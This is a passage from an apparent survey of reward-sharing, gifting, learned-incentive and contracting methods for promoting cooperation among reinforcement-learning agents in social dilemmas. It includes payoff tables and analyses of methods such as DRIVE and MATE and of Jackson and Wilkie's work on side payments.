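At each step, an agent's upper policy uses its observation of the surroundings to set the shares of reward the agent will give away. The lower policy receives the same observation, along with the shares the agent's neighbours have offered, and chooses an action. The agents then exchange rewards according to these shares, and update the two policies alternately. The lower policy learns to maximise the agent's own reward after transfers, but the upper policy is designed to maximise the total reward of all agents. The experiment therefore does not show that selfish agents would choose these shares.

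The simplest test is a corridor with a goal at each end and one in the middle. Two agents can each walk to their own end and earn about 1, or race for the middle and earn about 0.5 on average. The agents quickly learned to cooperate after one of them gave its whole reward to the other. This was far more than cooperation needed. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so an agent that turns to the middle avoids only a small penalty but reduces its partner's reward by about 1. Giving away a small share is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and half is enough to remove the fear of cooperating alone.

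The two larger tests compare learned shares with fixed ones. In Jungle, 20 agents look for food worth 1 point and can attack one another. The attacker gains 2 points and the victim loses 4. In Traffic, each agent controls the lights at one junction. Higher numbers are better in Jungle and worse in Traffic.

| Test | No sharing | Fixed shares | Learned shares | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
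| Jungle, reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Traffic on a grid of 36 junctions, red lights per junction | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Traffic in part of Shenzhen, red lights per junction | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

Agents in Traffic kept less of their reward during the two busy periods, and least during the busier one. A fixed share cannot adjust in this way. But Yi and colleagues report only one fixed share for each test, and a different one might have narrowed the gap.

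The payoffs in Jungle also imply a rough threshold. An agent has three neighbours and gains at most 2 by attacking one of them. If all agents divide the reward they give away equally among their neighbours, an agent no longer gains by attacking when each keeps 40 per cent or less of its own reward. Yi and colleagues do not report how much the agents in Jungle kept, so the learned shares cannot be compared with this threshold.

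Designers have also changed shares by hand, as they did for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. According to Gemp and colleagues, each agent's reward first gave a weight of 76 per cent to its own result and 6 per cent to each teammate's, and the designers gradually moved this to 20 per cent for everyone. Such a schedule is easy to set when the team is meant to end up pooling its rewards, but if the target is less than full pooling, someone has to know how much sharing to stop at.

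### Gifts, learned incentives and traded shares

Other early methods let an agent give reward directly to its peers. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lupu and Precup gave agents an extra action that sends 1 point to another agent, and tested it in a harvesting game. Under one of their three budget rules, the giver loses the point it sends, so selfish agents tend to learn to stop giving. Wang and colleagues found in Stag Hunt that gifts made before then can still change the behavior agents end up learning.

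Agents can also keep exchanging gifts that have no effect on cooperation. If ten agents each give every other agent 1 point every round, each gives away 9 points and receives 9, and nobody has more reason to cooperate. Gifts create an incentive to cooperate only if an agent receives more after cooperating than after defecting.

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang and colleagues gave each agent a second neural network that sets how much reward to give the other agents based on their actions. The agent trains this network to raise its own reward from the game, minus a penalty for giving. The training accounts for how payments change the recipients' behaviour, so it can favour gifts that look like a pure loss in the short term.

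As Gemp and colleagues point out, this foresight requires each agent to have access to the others' policies, payment rules and returns. The payments also add new reward to the game, and the penalty only approximately balances the budget.

The test results for learned incentives are mixed. Yang and colleagues reported almost the highest possible total reward in a small version of Clean Up where ordinary selfish learners failed. But Gemp and colleagues found that selfish learners with a different algorithm succeeded there without incentives, so results from that version are weak evidence of how well incentives work. When Yi and colleagues used learned incentives as a comparison, agents earned 0 per step in Jungle, and drivers in the traffic grid met 7.74 red lights per junction, ten times as many as with no sharing. Yi and colleagues suggest that the agents could not tell their changing neighbours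 apart in Jungle and that the method is sensitive to its settings. Researchers often tune comparison methods less than their own, so these figures may understate what learned incentives can do.

Schmid and colleagues proposed a market in which agents trade shares of their future rewards. Willis and colleagues consider it the closest method to their own but object that traders must agree on a fair price. This is hard in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma because a quarter of one agent's reward is worth 0.25 if both agents defect and 0.75 if both cooperate, and which they do depends on the trade. If each buys a quarter of the other's reward, they reach the exchange threshold. If only one of them buys, both still defect, and a buyer who paid more than 0.25 has lost money.

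### When the scale of rewards changes

Payments of a fixed size must change when the game's rewards are rescaled, while shares can stay the same. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents reward one another with tokens of value *x*. Altmann and colleagues show that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires *x* to be at least the larger of *P* − *S* and (*T* − *R*)/3, in the earlier payoff notation. This threshold is 1 in the opening game. If all the game's rewards double, the threshold rises to 2 and tokens worth 1 are too small, although the dilemma is otherwise the same.

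Learned payments can fail in the same way if the reward scale changes after agents learn them. Altmann and colleagues add that rescaling rewards to a standard size, the usual remedy in reinforcement learning, does not resolve the dilemma. It makes selfish agents learn the same way at every scale, so they defect at every scale.

Their own method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), calculates payments from current rewards. After each step:

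1. An agent checks whether its result was at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, so a negative difference is a penalty.
4. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it sent out from its own reward, so a negative difference compensates it.

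If one agent repeatedly exploits another in the opening game, it reports 4 and the victim's average is 0. The difference is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 4. Two agents that always cooperate have equal rewards, so neither transfers any to the other. Doubling all rewards doubles the differences, and adding a constant to all of them leaves the differences unchanged.

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with other methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and a harvesting game with twelve. Each method had 20 runs. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in Coins and the harvesting game, and MATE did slightly better in the latter. The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

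| Change over 4,000 rounds of training | Effect on DRIVE |
|---|---|
| Rewards grow steadily to five times their size | No significant effect |
| Rewards shrink to about 2 per cent of their size | No significant effect |
| Rewards start at ten times their size and grow in steps | No significant effect |
| Rewards rise and fall in shrinking waves | Brief drops when rewards are close to zero, then recovery |

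MATE lost much of its cooperation in every combination of game and change except the harvesting game with steadily growing rewards. In some cases it did worse than using no incentives. Learned incentives held up in Coins with four agents but deteriorated in the other games.

The token threshold explains the failures when rewards grow, but not when they shrink. With smaller rewards, a token worth 1 is more than the Prisoner's Dilemma requires, yet cooperation still fell. Altmann and colleagues say incentives can become too strong in this case, but they do not explain why that would lead to defection.

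Reward exchange with a fixed share *s* is as robust as DRIVE to a change that affects everyone's rewards equally, because *s\** does not depend on the scale of rewards. The experiments are therefore evidence against fixed payments but not against fixed shares.

DRIVE also transfers far more than the minimum needed. A lone defector in the opening game needs to hand over only 1, but after repeated exploitation it hands over 4. This has the same effect as exchange at *s* = 0, where each agent gives its entire reward to the other. The large penalty helps noisy learners because it makes cooperating better by 3 points, but it builds up gradually. After a single defection among long-standing cooperators, the victim's average is still about 3, so the defector hands over 1 and just breaks even in that step. It loses more later, as the two agents' averages diverge.

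The method works less well when agents have unequal rewards. In the game with a large and a small player, mutual cooperation earns them 9 and 3. If both report their rewards, as the rule requires when results match expectations, the large player gives the small one the difference of 6 twice, leaving them with −3 and 15. The large player would get 0 by repeatedly defecting alone, so it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes similar agents, and their proofs cover only changes that affect every agent's rewards equally.

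With more than two agents, the payments need not balance either. A defector pays only the largest penalty that its neighbours report, but every exploited neighbour receives compensation. If two neighbours each report a penalty of 4, the defector loses 4 and the neighbours gain 8 between them, so the other 4 must come from outside the game.

DRIVE also depends on defectors reporting their own gains. In a worked example, Altmann and colleagues show that a defector keeps its full reward if it sends no report. They argue that this defector gives up the benefits of later exchanges, but two equal cooperators gain nothing from those exchanges. In larger groups, false responses can also cause unjustified penalties. The rule therefore must be built into the agents or enforced from outside.

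### Paying a partner whose costs are unknown

According to the Coase theorem in economics, people affected by one another's actions can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining is easy. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) examines whether this holds when players have to learn their own preferences. It models the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a player learns the value of each option only by trying it. Both players are learning, and one can offer transfers to the other, whose actions affect it.

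In the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose owner 1 knows that it can give agent 2 up to 3 for cooperating without ending up worse off, but does not know that 1 is enough. It could offer 1.50, wait to see whether agent 2 learns to cooperate, and halve the remaining range each time. After six offers, it would know the smallest sufficient amount to within 0.05.

But agent 2 responds slowly to offers near the threshold. If an offer makes cooperating better by 0.05, an agent with a total regret of 100 points can defect up to 2,000 times, and an owner that waits a few hundred rounds may conclude that the offer is too low. A fixed offer of 1.50 lowers the limit to 200 defections but gives away 0.50 more per round than the minimum, so searching for the exact minimum is worthwhile only if the arrangement will last a long time.

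### Signs that the adjustment has failed

Total reward alone does not show why a method failed. An experimenter should also record how much changes hands and how transfers respond to behaviour:

| What the records show | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers fall to zero and defection continues | Small transfers cost the giver and change nothing | Start with larger transfers and hold them until the others have learned |
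| Large transfers continue without more cooperation | Transfers cancel out or do not depend on behaviour | Compare what agents receive after cooperating and after defecting |
| Cooperation falls when rewards grow | Payments have a fixed size | Divide the payment by the current gain from defecting |
| Shares stop changing and total reward stays low | Agents have settled at a poor outcome | Restart with more sharing |
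| Cooperation and sharing rise and fall together | Agents react to each other's adjustments | Freeze the shares and continue training |

Agents in Stag Hunt may need transfers only to reach mutual cooperation, so it is not always a problem if transfers later fall to zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation that continues after transfers stop must have another cause, such as repeated play or agents that have not yet learned to defect.

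### Adaptive or fixed

If agents exchange a fixed share of their rewards, that share must be large enough for the moment when defecting does the least harm relative to its gain. Suppose defecting usually harms the other agent three times as much as it benefits the defector, but only one and a half times as much during busy periods. Each agent could keep 75 per cent of its own reward most of the time but only 60 per cent when it is busy, so with a fixed share it could keep only 60 per cent throughout. In a small group of equals, this makes little difference because the extra transfers cancel out. Adjusting the share is more useful when the agents that affect one another keep changing, as in Jungle, or when a fixed share would have to be close to complete pooling.

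Agents that can adjust their reward shares must learn how much to share as well as how to act. This creates two problems that fixed shares avoid. When an agent changes its shares, the others' rewards change too, so policies that suited the old shares may no longer suit the new ones. An agent may also reduce its share once the others cooperate.

Where training takes little compute, a designer can use an adaptive method to find a pattern of shares and then freeze it. Training new selfish agents under the frozen shares shows whether the pattern itself supports cooperation or whether cooperation depended on constant adjustment. If the new agents cooperate, the designer can let each agent keep slightly more of its own reward and repeat the test until cooperation fails.

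## Whether self-interested agents would accept the exchange

Agents don't always gain by signing an agreement, even if it would make cooperation their best choice once signed. Before play, each agent compares its expected reward with and without the agreement. In the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents gain by signing, since each gets a reward of 3 with the agreement and 1 without it.

In the other two example games, the comparison depends on what an agent thinks will happen if nobody signs:

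| Game and expected outcome without an agreement | Not signed | Signed | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken: the agent defects alone | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Chicken: the agent cooperates alone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt: both defect | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt: both cooperate | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In Chicken, an agent that believes its partner will cooperate with probability *p* expects to earn 4*p* by defecting, so it refuses to sign if *p* is above three quarters. If both agents are this confident, they both refuse, defect and earn nothing.

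A signing fee can solve this problem if the agents agree about which of them would otherwise cooperate alone. That agent gains 2 from the agreement and the other loses 1, so both are better off if the first pays the second any fee between 1 and 2. The fee does not depend on what either agent does afterwards, so it leaves the incentive to cooperate unchanged.

### When one agent starts out richer

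Willis and colleagues say agents commit to transfers voluntarily, "in a manner that benefits all participants". This is true in a symmetric game whenever the alternative is mutual defection, because the transfers between cooperators cancel out. In an unequal game, equal exchange moves reward from agents that earn more to those that earn less, so an agent can lose by committing even if everyone then cooperates.

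Suppose one agent in the opening Prisoner's Dilemma receives 10 extra points in every outcome. The extra points do not depend on what anyone does, so *s\** remains 3/4. Without an agreement, the richer agent earns 11 and the poorer one earns 1. If both cooperate, keep three quarters of their rewards and give the rest to each other, they end up with 10.5 and 5.5. The richer agent loses half a point by signing, although the agreement raises the total from 12 to 16.

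The two agents could exclude the fixed 10 points from the exchange, or the poorer agent could pay a signing fee between 0.5 and 4.5. Either way, they cannot tell from *s\** alone whether they have a deal both will accept. They may also disagree about a deal that benefits both, as the large and small players did over surplus reward.

### Staying out while the others cooperate

With three or more agents, one can refuse to sign and still benefit from an agreement among the rest. Economists call this the hold-out problem. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with evenly spread benefits, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two. The table follows from these payoffs:

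| Who signs | Each signer earns | Each outsider earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | – | 9 |
| Two | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| One or none | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If one agent stays out, the other two can redirect the share it would have received to each other, so that each keeps 60 per cent and gives 40 per cent to its partner. Before the exchange, defecting raises a signer's reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 1.5, so the threshold is 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent, the same as when all three sign. The two still gain from signing, since their rewards rise from 1 to 1.5 each. An agent that expects the other two to sign therefore earns more by staying out, 4 instead of 3.

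The problem gets worse in larger groups when the total benefit of cooperating stays at 3. Suppose *k* of *n* agents sign and cooperate. Each signer earns 3(*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and the agreement is worthwhile for them only if this exceeds 1. Once there are more signers than that requires, any of them can leave without ending the agreement and gain 1 by doing so. The only agreement that nobody wants to leave or join is therefore the smallest worthwhile one:

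| Agents in the group | Signers in the stable agreement | Each signer earns | Each outsider earns | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 35 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.70 |

If all agents signed, the average would be 3 in every row. The share that signers can keep does not depend on how many others sign, so offering better terms within the limit set by *s\** does not get the outsiders to sign.

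Learners that decide by trial and error whether to sign have the same problem. In the three-player game, if each of the others signs with probability *q*, signing earns *q*(1 − 2*q*) more than refusing. In a large population that meets in random groups of three, the proportion of agents that sign therefore settles at one half. All three sign in only one group in eight, and the average reward is 1.75. If the same three learners always play together, two end up signing and the third permanently refuses.

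Hold-outs are less of a problem when each agent affects only one neighbour. In the three-player ring, player 3's cooperation benefits only player 1. If player 1 refuses to sign, players 2 and 3 gain nothing from player 3's cooperation, so player 1 earns 1 instead of 3. Each agent therefore has a reason to sign under this structure, which also lets agents keep more of their rewards.

### Requiring every signature

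A unanimity clause makes the agreement void unless every agent signs. In the three-player game with evenly spread benefits, the clause reduces what an agent earns by refusing from 4 to 1, while signing earns it 3 if the other two also sign. If either of the others refuses, its choice makes no difference. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better when the other two sign.

The clause works only if something prevents players 2 and 3 from signing a new agreement with each other after player 1 refuses and the original one lapses. Signing would still raise their rewards from 1 to 1.5. If player 1 foresees that they will sign, it expects to earn 4 after all, so it refuses. A deadline after which no contract can take effect before play begins would prevent the smaller agreement. A promise between players 2 and 3 not to sign one is not enough, because both gain by releasing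 each other from it.

Unanimity also gives every player a veto. Once two players have signed, each would give up as much as 2 to save the deal. The third could therefore demand up to 4 for its signature, leaving it with 7 of the total 9. To prevent this, the players can sign simultaneously or refuse to negotiate terms that are the same for everyone.

Accidental failures to sign matter more as the group grows. If each of 100 agents mistakenly fails to sign 1 per cent of the time, all 100 sign only 37 per cent of the time. Requiring fewer signatures does not add a safety margin among self-interested agents. If an agreement among ten agents needs only nine signatures, the tenth agent earns 4 by staying out and 3 by signing, so exactly nine sign. Losing any one of them still ends the agreement.

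Learners may also fail to discover that signing is worthwhile. Under a unanimity clause, signing earns an agent 2 more than refusing, but only when every other agent signs. If each of the others signs half the time, the average advantage is 0.5 with three agents and less than 0.004 with ten. A designer can avoid this problem by starting learners from policies that usually sign.

### Players who write their own offers

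So far, the agents have only accepted or refused a fixed proposal. Jackson and Wilkie examine what happens when players design the payments themselves. All players simultaneously announce binding promises to pay one another amounts that can depend on everyone's actions, and then they play the game. All players know all the payoffs, and making promises costs nothing.

Such players could always promise the payments that support the best outcome, so one might expect them to reach it. In the earlier public goods example, each player earns 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player earns −1 and the other earns 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contributing is an equilibrium.

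But a player can do better by changing its promise. Suppose the column player promises 2 for the row player's contribution. Instead of promising 2 in return, the row player promises to pay the column player slightly more than 1 for each contribution, including the row player's own. Paying for its own contribution cancels part of the column player's subsidy, so not contributing becomes the row player's dominant action. The column player then earns slightly more by contributing alone than by not contributing. The row player ends up with nearly 3 instead of 2, but the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

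Jackson and Wilkie measure this temptation by a player's "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it alone could make promises, assuming the worst equilibrium that could follow. With two players, an outcome can survive the promising stage only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. A player who would get less can cancel its partner's promises by promising the same amounts back, and then add the promises it would have made alone.

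The table compares solo payoffs with the rewards from mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie give the values for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public good, and those for Chicken and Stag Hunt follow from their definition.

| Game | Each player's reward when both cooperate | Solo payoff | Can mutual cooperation survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | No |
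| Stag Hunt | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Public good with two contributors | 2 | 3 | No |

In Chicken, a player can commit to defecting by promising to pay its partner a large sum if the player ever cooperates. The partner then cooperates, and the player earns 4 without paying anything. Both players want to do this, but their payoffs from doing it alone add up to 8, while the game offers at most 6 in total.

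The Prisoner's Dilemma only just passes the test. One player can defect and give the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate anyway, which leaves the defector with nearly 3. In the earlier notation, this strategy yields *T* − (*P* − *S*), so mutual cooperation fails the test if greed, *T* − *R*, exceeds fear, *P* − *S*. Greater fear helps because it increases the payment a player needs to cooperate alone. If the reward for defecting alone rises from 4 to 4.5, each player can secure 3.5 and mutual cooperation fails the test. Equal exchange would still resolve that game if each player kept less than two thirds of its reward.

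The same difficulty arises in the two-player commons, whose payoffs match Jackson and Wilkie's example of two competing firms. One player can take 0.6 of the resource and give the other a reward of 0.04 for taking nothing. The first player then earns 0.2, whereas an equal division of the best outcome would give it 0.125.

Letting players make promises can even destroy cooperation that was already an equilibrium. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, the best equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 2, but either player can use promises to steer play towards a different equilibrium that gives that player 3 and the other nothing, so the best equilibrium does not survive.

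### Whether a signed exchange withstands later offers

Players might sign a reward exchange and then undermine it with new promises. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a first contract that splits the total reward evenly in every outcome, which in a two-player game is exchange at *s* = 1/2. Both players then want the same outcome, so neither gains by using new promises to change it.

Their theorem implies that symmetric two-player dilemmas need less sharing than this. At any *s* between 1/2 and *s\**, no outcome gives either player more than mutual cooperation does. A player's promises can only give reward away, so its solo payoff cannot exceed what it earns from mutual cooperation, which therefore remains stable. In the public good, for example, *s\** is 0.6. At that level, a player that lets the other contribute alone earns 2, the same as when both contribute. The smallest exchange that resolves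 such a game is therefore also enough to keep later side payments from undoing cooperation.

This does not show that the players would agree to the exchange. Jackson and Wilkie caution that players negotiating a first contract know they can still make their own promises if the talks fail. A player that hopes to commit itself to defecting in Chicken therefore has a reason to refuse to negotiate.

### Why a third player can help

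Jackson and Wilkie reach a much more favourable result for three or more players. Suitable promises can then support any outcome that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In a strict social dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium and everyone prefers mutual cooperation, so promises can always support mutual cooperation.

The difference comes from how easily players can undo a commitment. Suppose a player promises a large sum *M* to each of the others if it defects. With two players, the partner can cancel this by promising *M* back. With three, cancelling it means promising 2*M* while receiving only *M*, which is too expensive if *M* is large. Two players can get the same advantage by having a third, who takes no part in the game, hold their deposits. In the public good, contributing becomes dominant if a player would lose a deposit of slightly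 more than 2 by not contributing.

The result is consistent with the hold-out problem because the two rest on different assumptions. Jackson and Wilkie show that cooperation can be *an* equilibrium, supported by the threat that players will return to mutual defection if anyone fails to make the expected promise. This threat works like a unanimity clause and has the same weakness. Jackson and Wilkie note that if all players but one could coordinate a change of plan, the result for larger groups would be much closer to the two-player result. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, two signers coordinate in this way when they make a new agreement after the third player refuses.

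The order of offers may matter too. Jackson and Wilkie argue that taking turns would change little as long as each player can respond to the other's contracts, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers support a certain type of efficient outcome more often than simultaneous offers do.

### The compensation mechanism

If players' freedom to design promises causes the problem, a designer can restrict what they may promise. The compensation mechanism does this, and it also leads to the right payment without an outsider needing to know the payoffs.

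Consider a factory whose output harms a laundry. The mechanism has two stages:

1. Each firm names a price per unit of output. The laundry's price is the tax that the factory will pay, and the factory's price is the compensation that the laundry will receive. The factory also pays a penalty if its price differs from the laundry's.
2. The factory chooses how much to produce.

Suppose each extra unit the factory produces costs the laundry 3. If the factory names a price of 4, the laundry gains 1 from every extra unit, so it names a lower tax to encourage production. The factory then wants to lower its own price to avoid the penalty. If the factory names 2, the laundry loses 1 on every extra unit and raises the tax. Both are willing to keep their prices only when both name 3, and the factory then takes the full harm into account.

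The firms must know the harm or be able to learn it. If they repeat the procedure, the factory can copy the laundry's last price while the laundry moves its price in whichever direction raises its profit. If the steps are small enough, they reach the right price even if neither knows the other's costs. Outside equilibrium, however, one firm's mistake can hurt the other. Adding a stage in which each firm may return to its original position removes this risk, but it again lets either firm veto the exchange.

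In a simpler version suited to the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player offers to pay the other for cooperating, and both then play knowing the offers. Jackson and Wilkie explain that such schemes can succeed where free contracting fails because players can pay only for each other's actions, so they cannot commit themselves to defecting by promising payments that depend on their own actions. A standard agreement that offers only one equal share imposes a similar restriction.

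### How people chose payments

Andreoni and Varian (1999) tested the simpler version with people in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*. In theory, players who reason backwards from the second stage choose payments that lead to an efficient outcome. Andreoni and Varian describe the support they found for this prediction as encouraging, but they also found evidence that people's tastes for cooperation and equity played a part.

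Charness and colleagues tested the same two-stage design on Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the players had different payoffs. Both players chose non-negative payments at the same time and could not withdraw them before play. In these games, every pair of payments that supports mutual cooperation in theory also leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium. A player can therefore offer a payment in the range that supports cooperation, and its partner may still defect out of distrust.

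In the game described earlier, a payment *p* between 8 and 16 offsets player 2's greed but not all of its fear. Player 2 then expects to gain by cooperating only if it thinks the probability that player 1 will cooperate is above (16 − *p*)/8. This threshold is 75 per cent at a payment of 10, 50 per cent at 12 and 25 per cent at 14. Each additional point offered leaves player 1 with one point less whenever player 2 cooperates, so player 1 has to weigh a smaller payment against a greater risk that cooperation fails.

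Payments in the sufficient range also differ in how they divide the gains. Without payments, mutual cooperation gives 40 to player 1 and 52 to player 2. If player 1 pays 12 and player 2 pays 16, they end up with 44 and 48. If player 1 pays 15 and player 2 pays 13, they end up with 38 and 54. Both pairs of payments support mutual cooperation as an equilibrium, but people who care about equity may respond to them differently. In a later experiment on the compensation mechanism, Bracht also examined how motives other than individual gain distort its incentives.

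These motives limit what the experiments can show about artificial learners. People who like cooperating may do so for less than the calculated payment, and people who resent an unequal division may refuse a larger one, but an agent that learns only from its own reward does neither. The participants also chose payments for actions, which have the same effect as equal exchange only in symmetric two-player games. A closer test would offer agents a contract with a single share *s*, record which agents sign at each value of *s*, and include a treatment in which the contract goes ahead without those who refuse.
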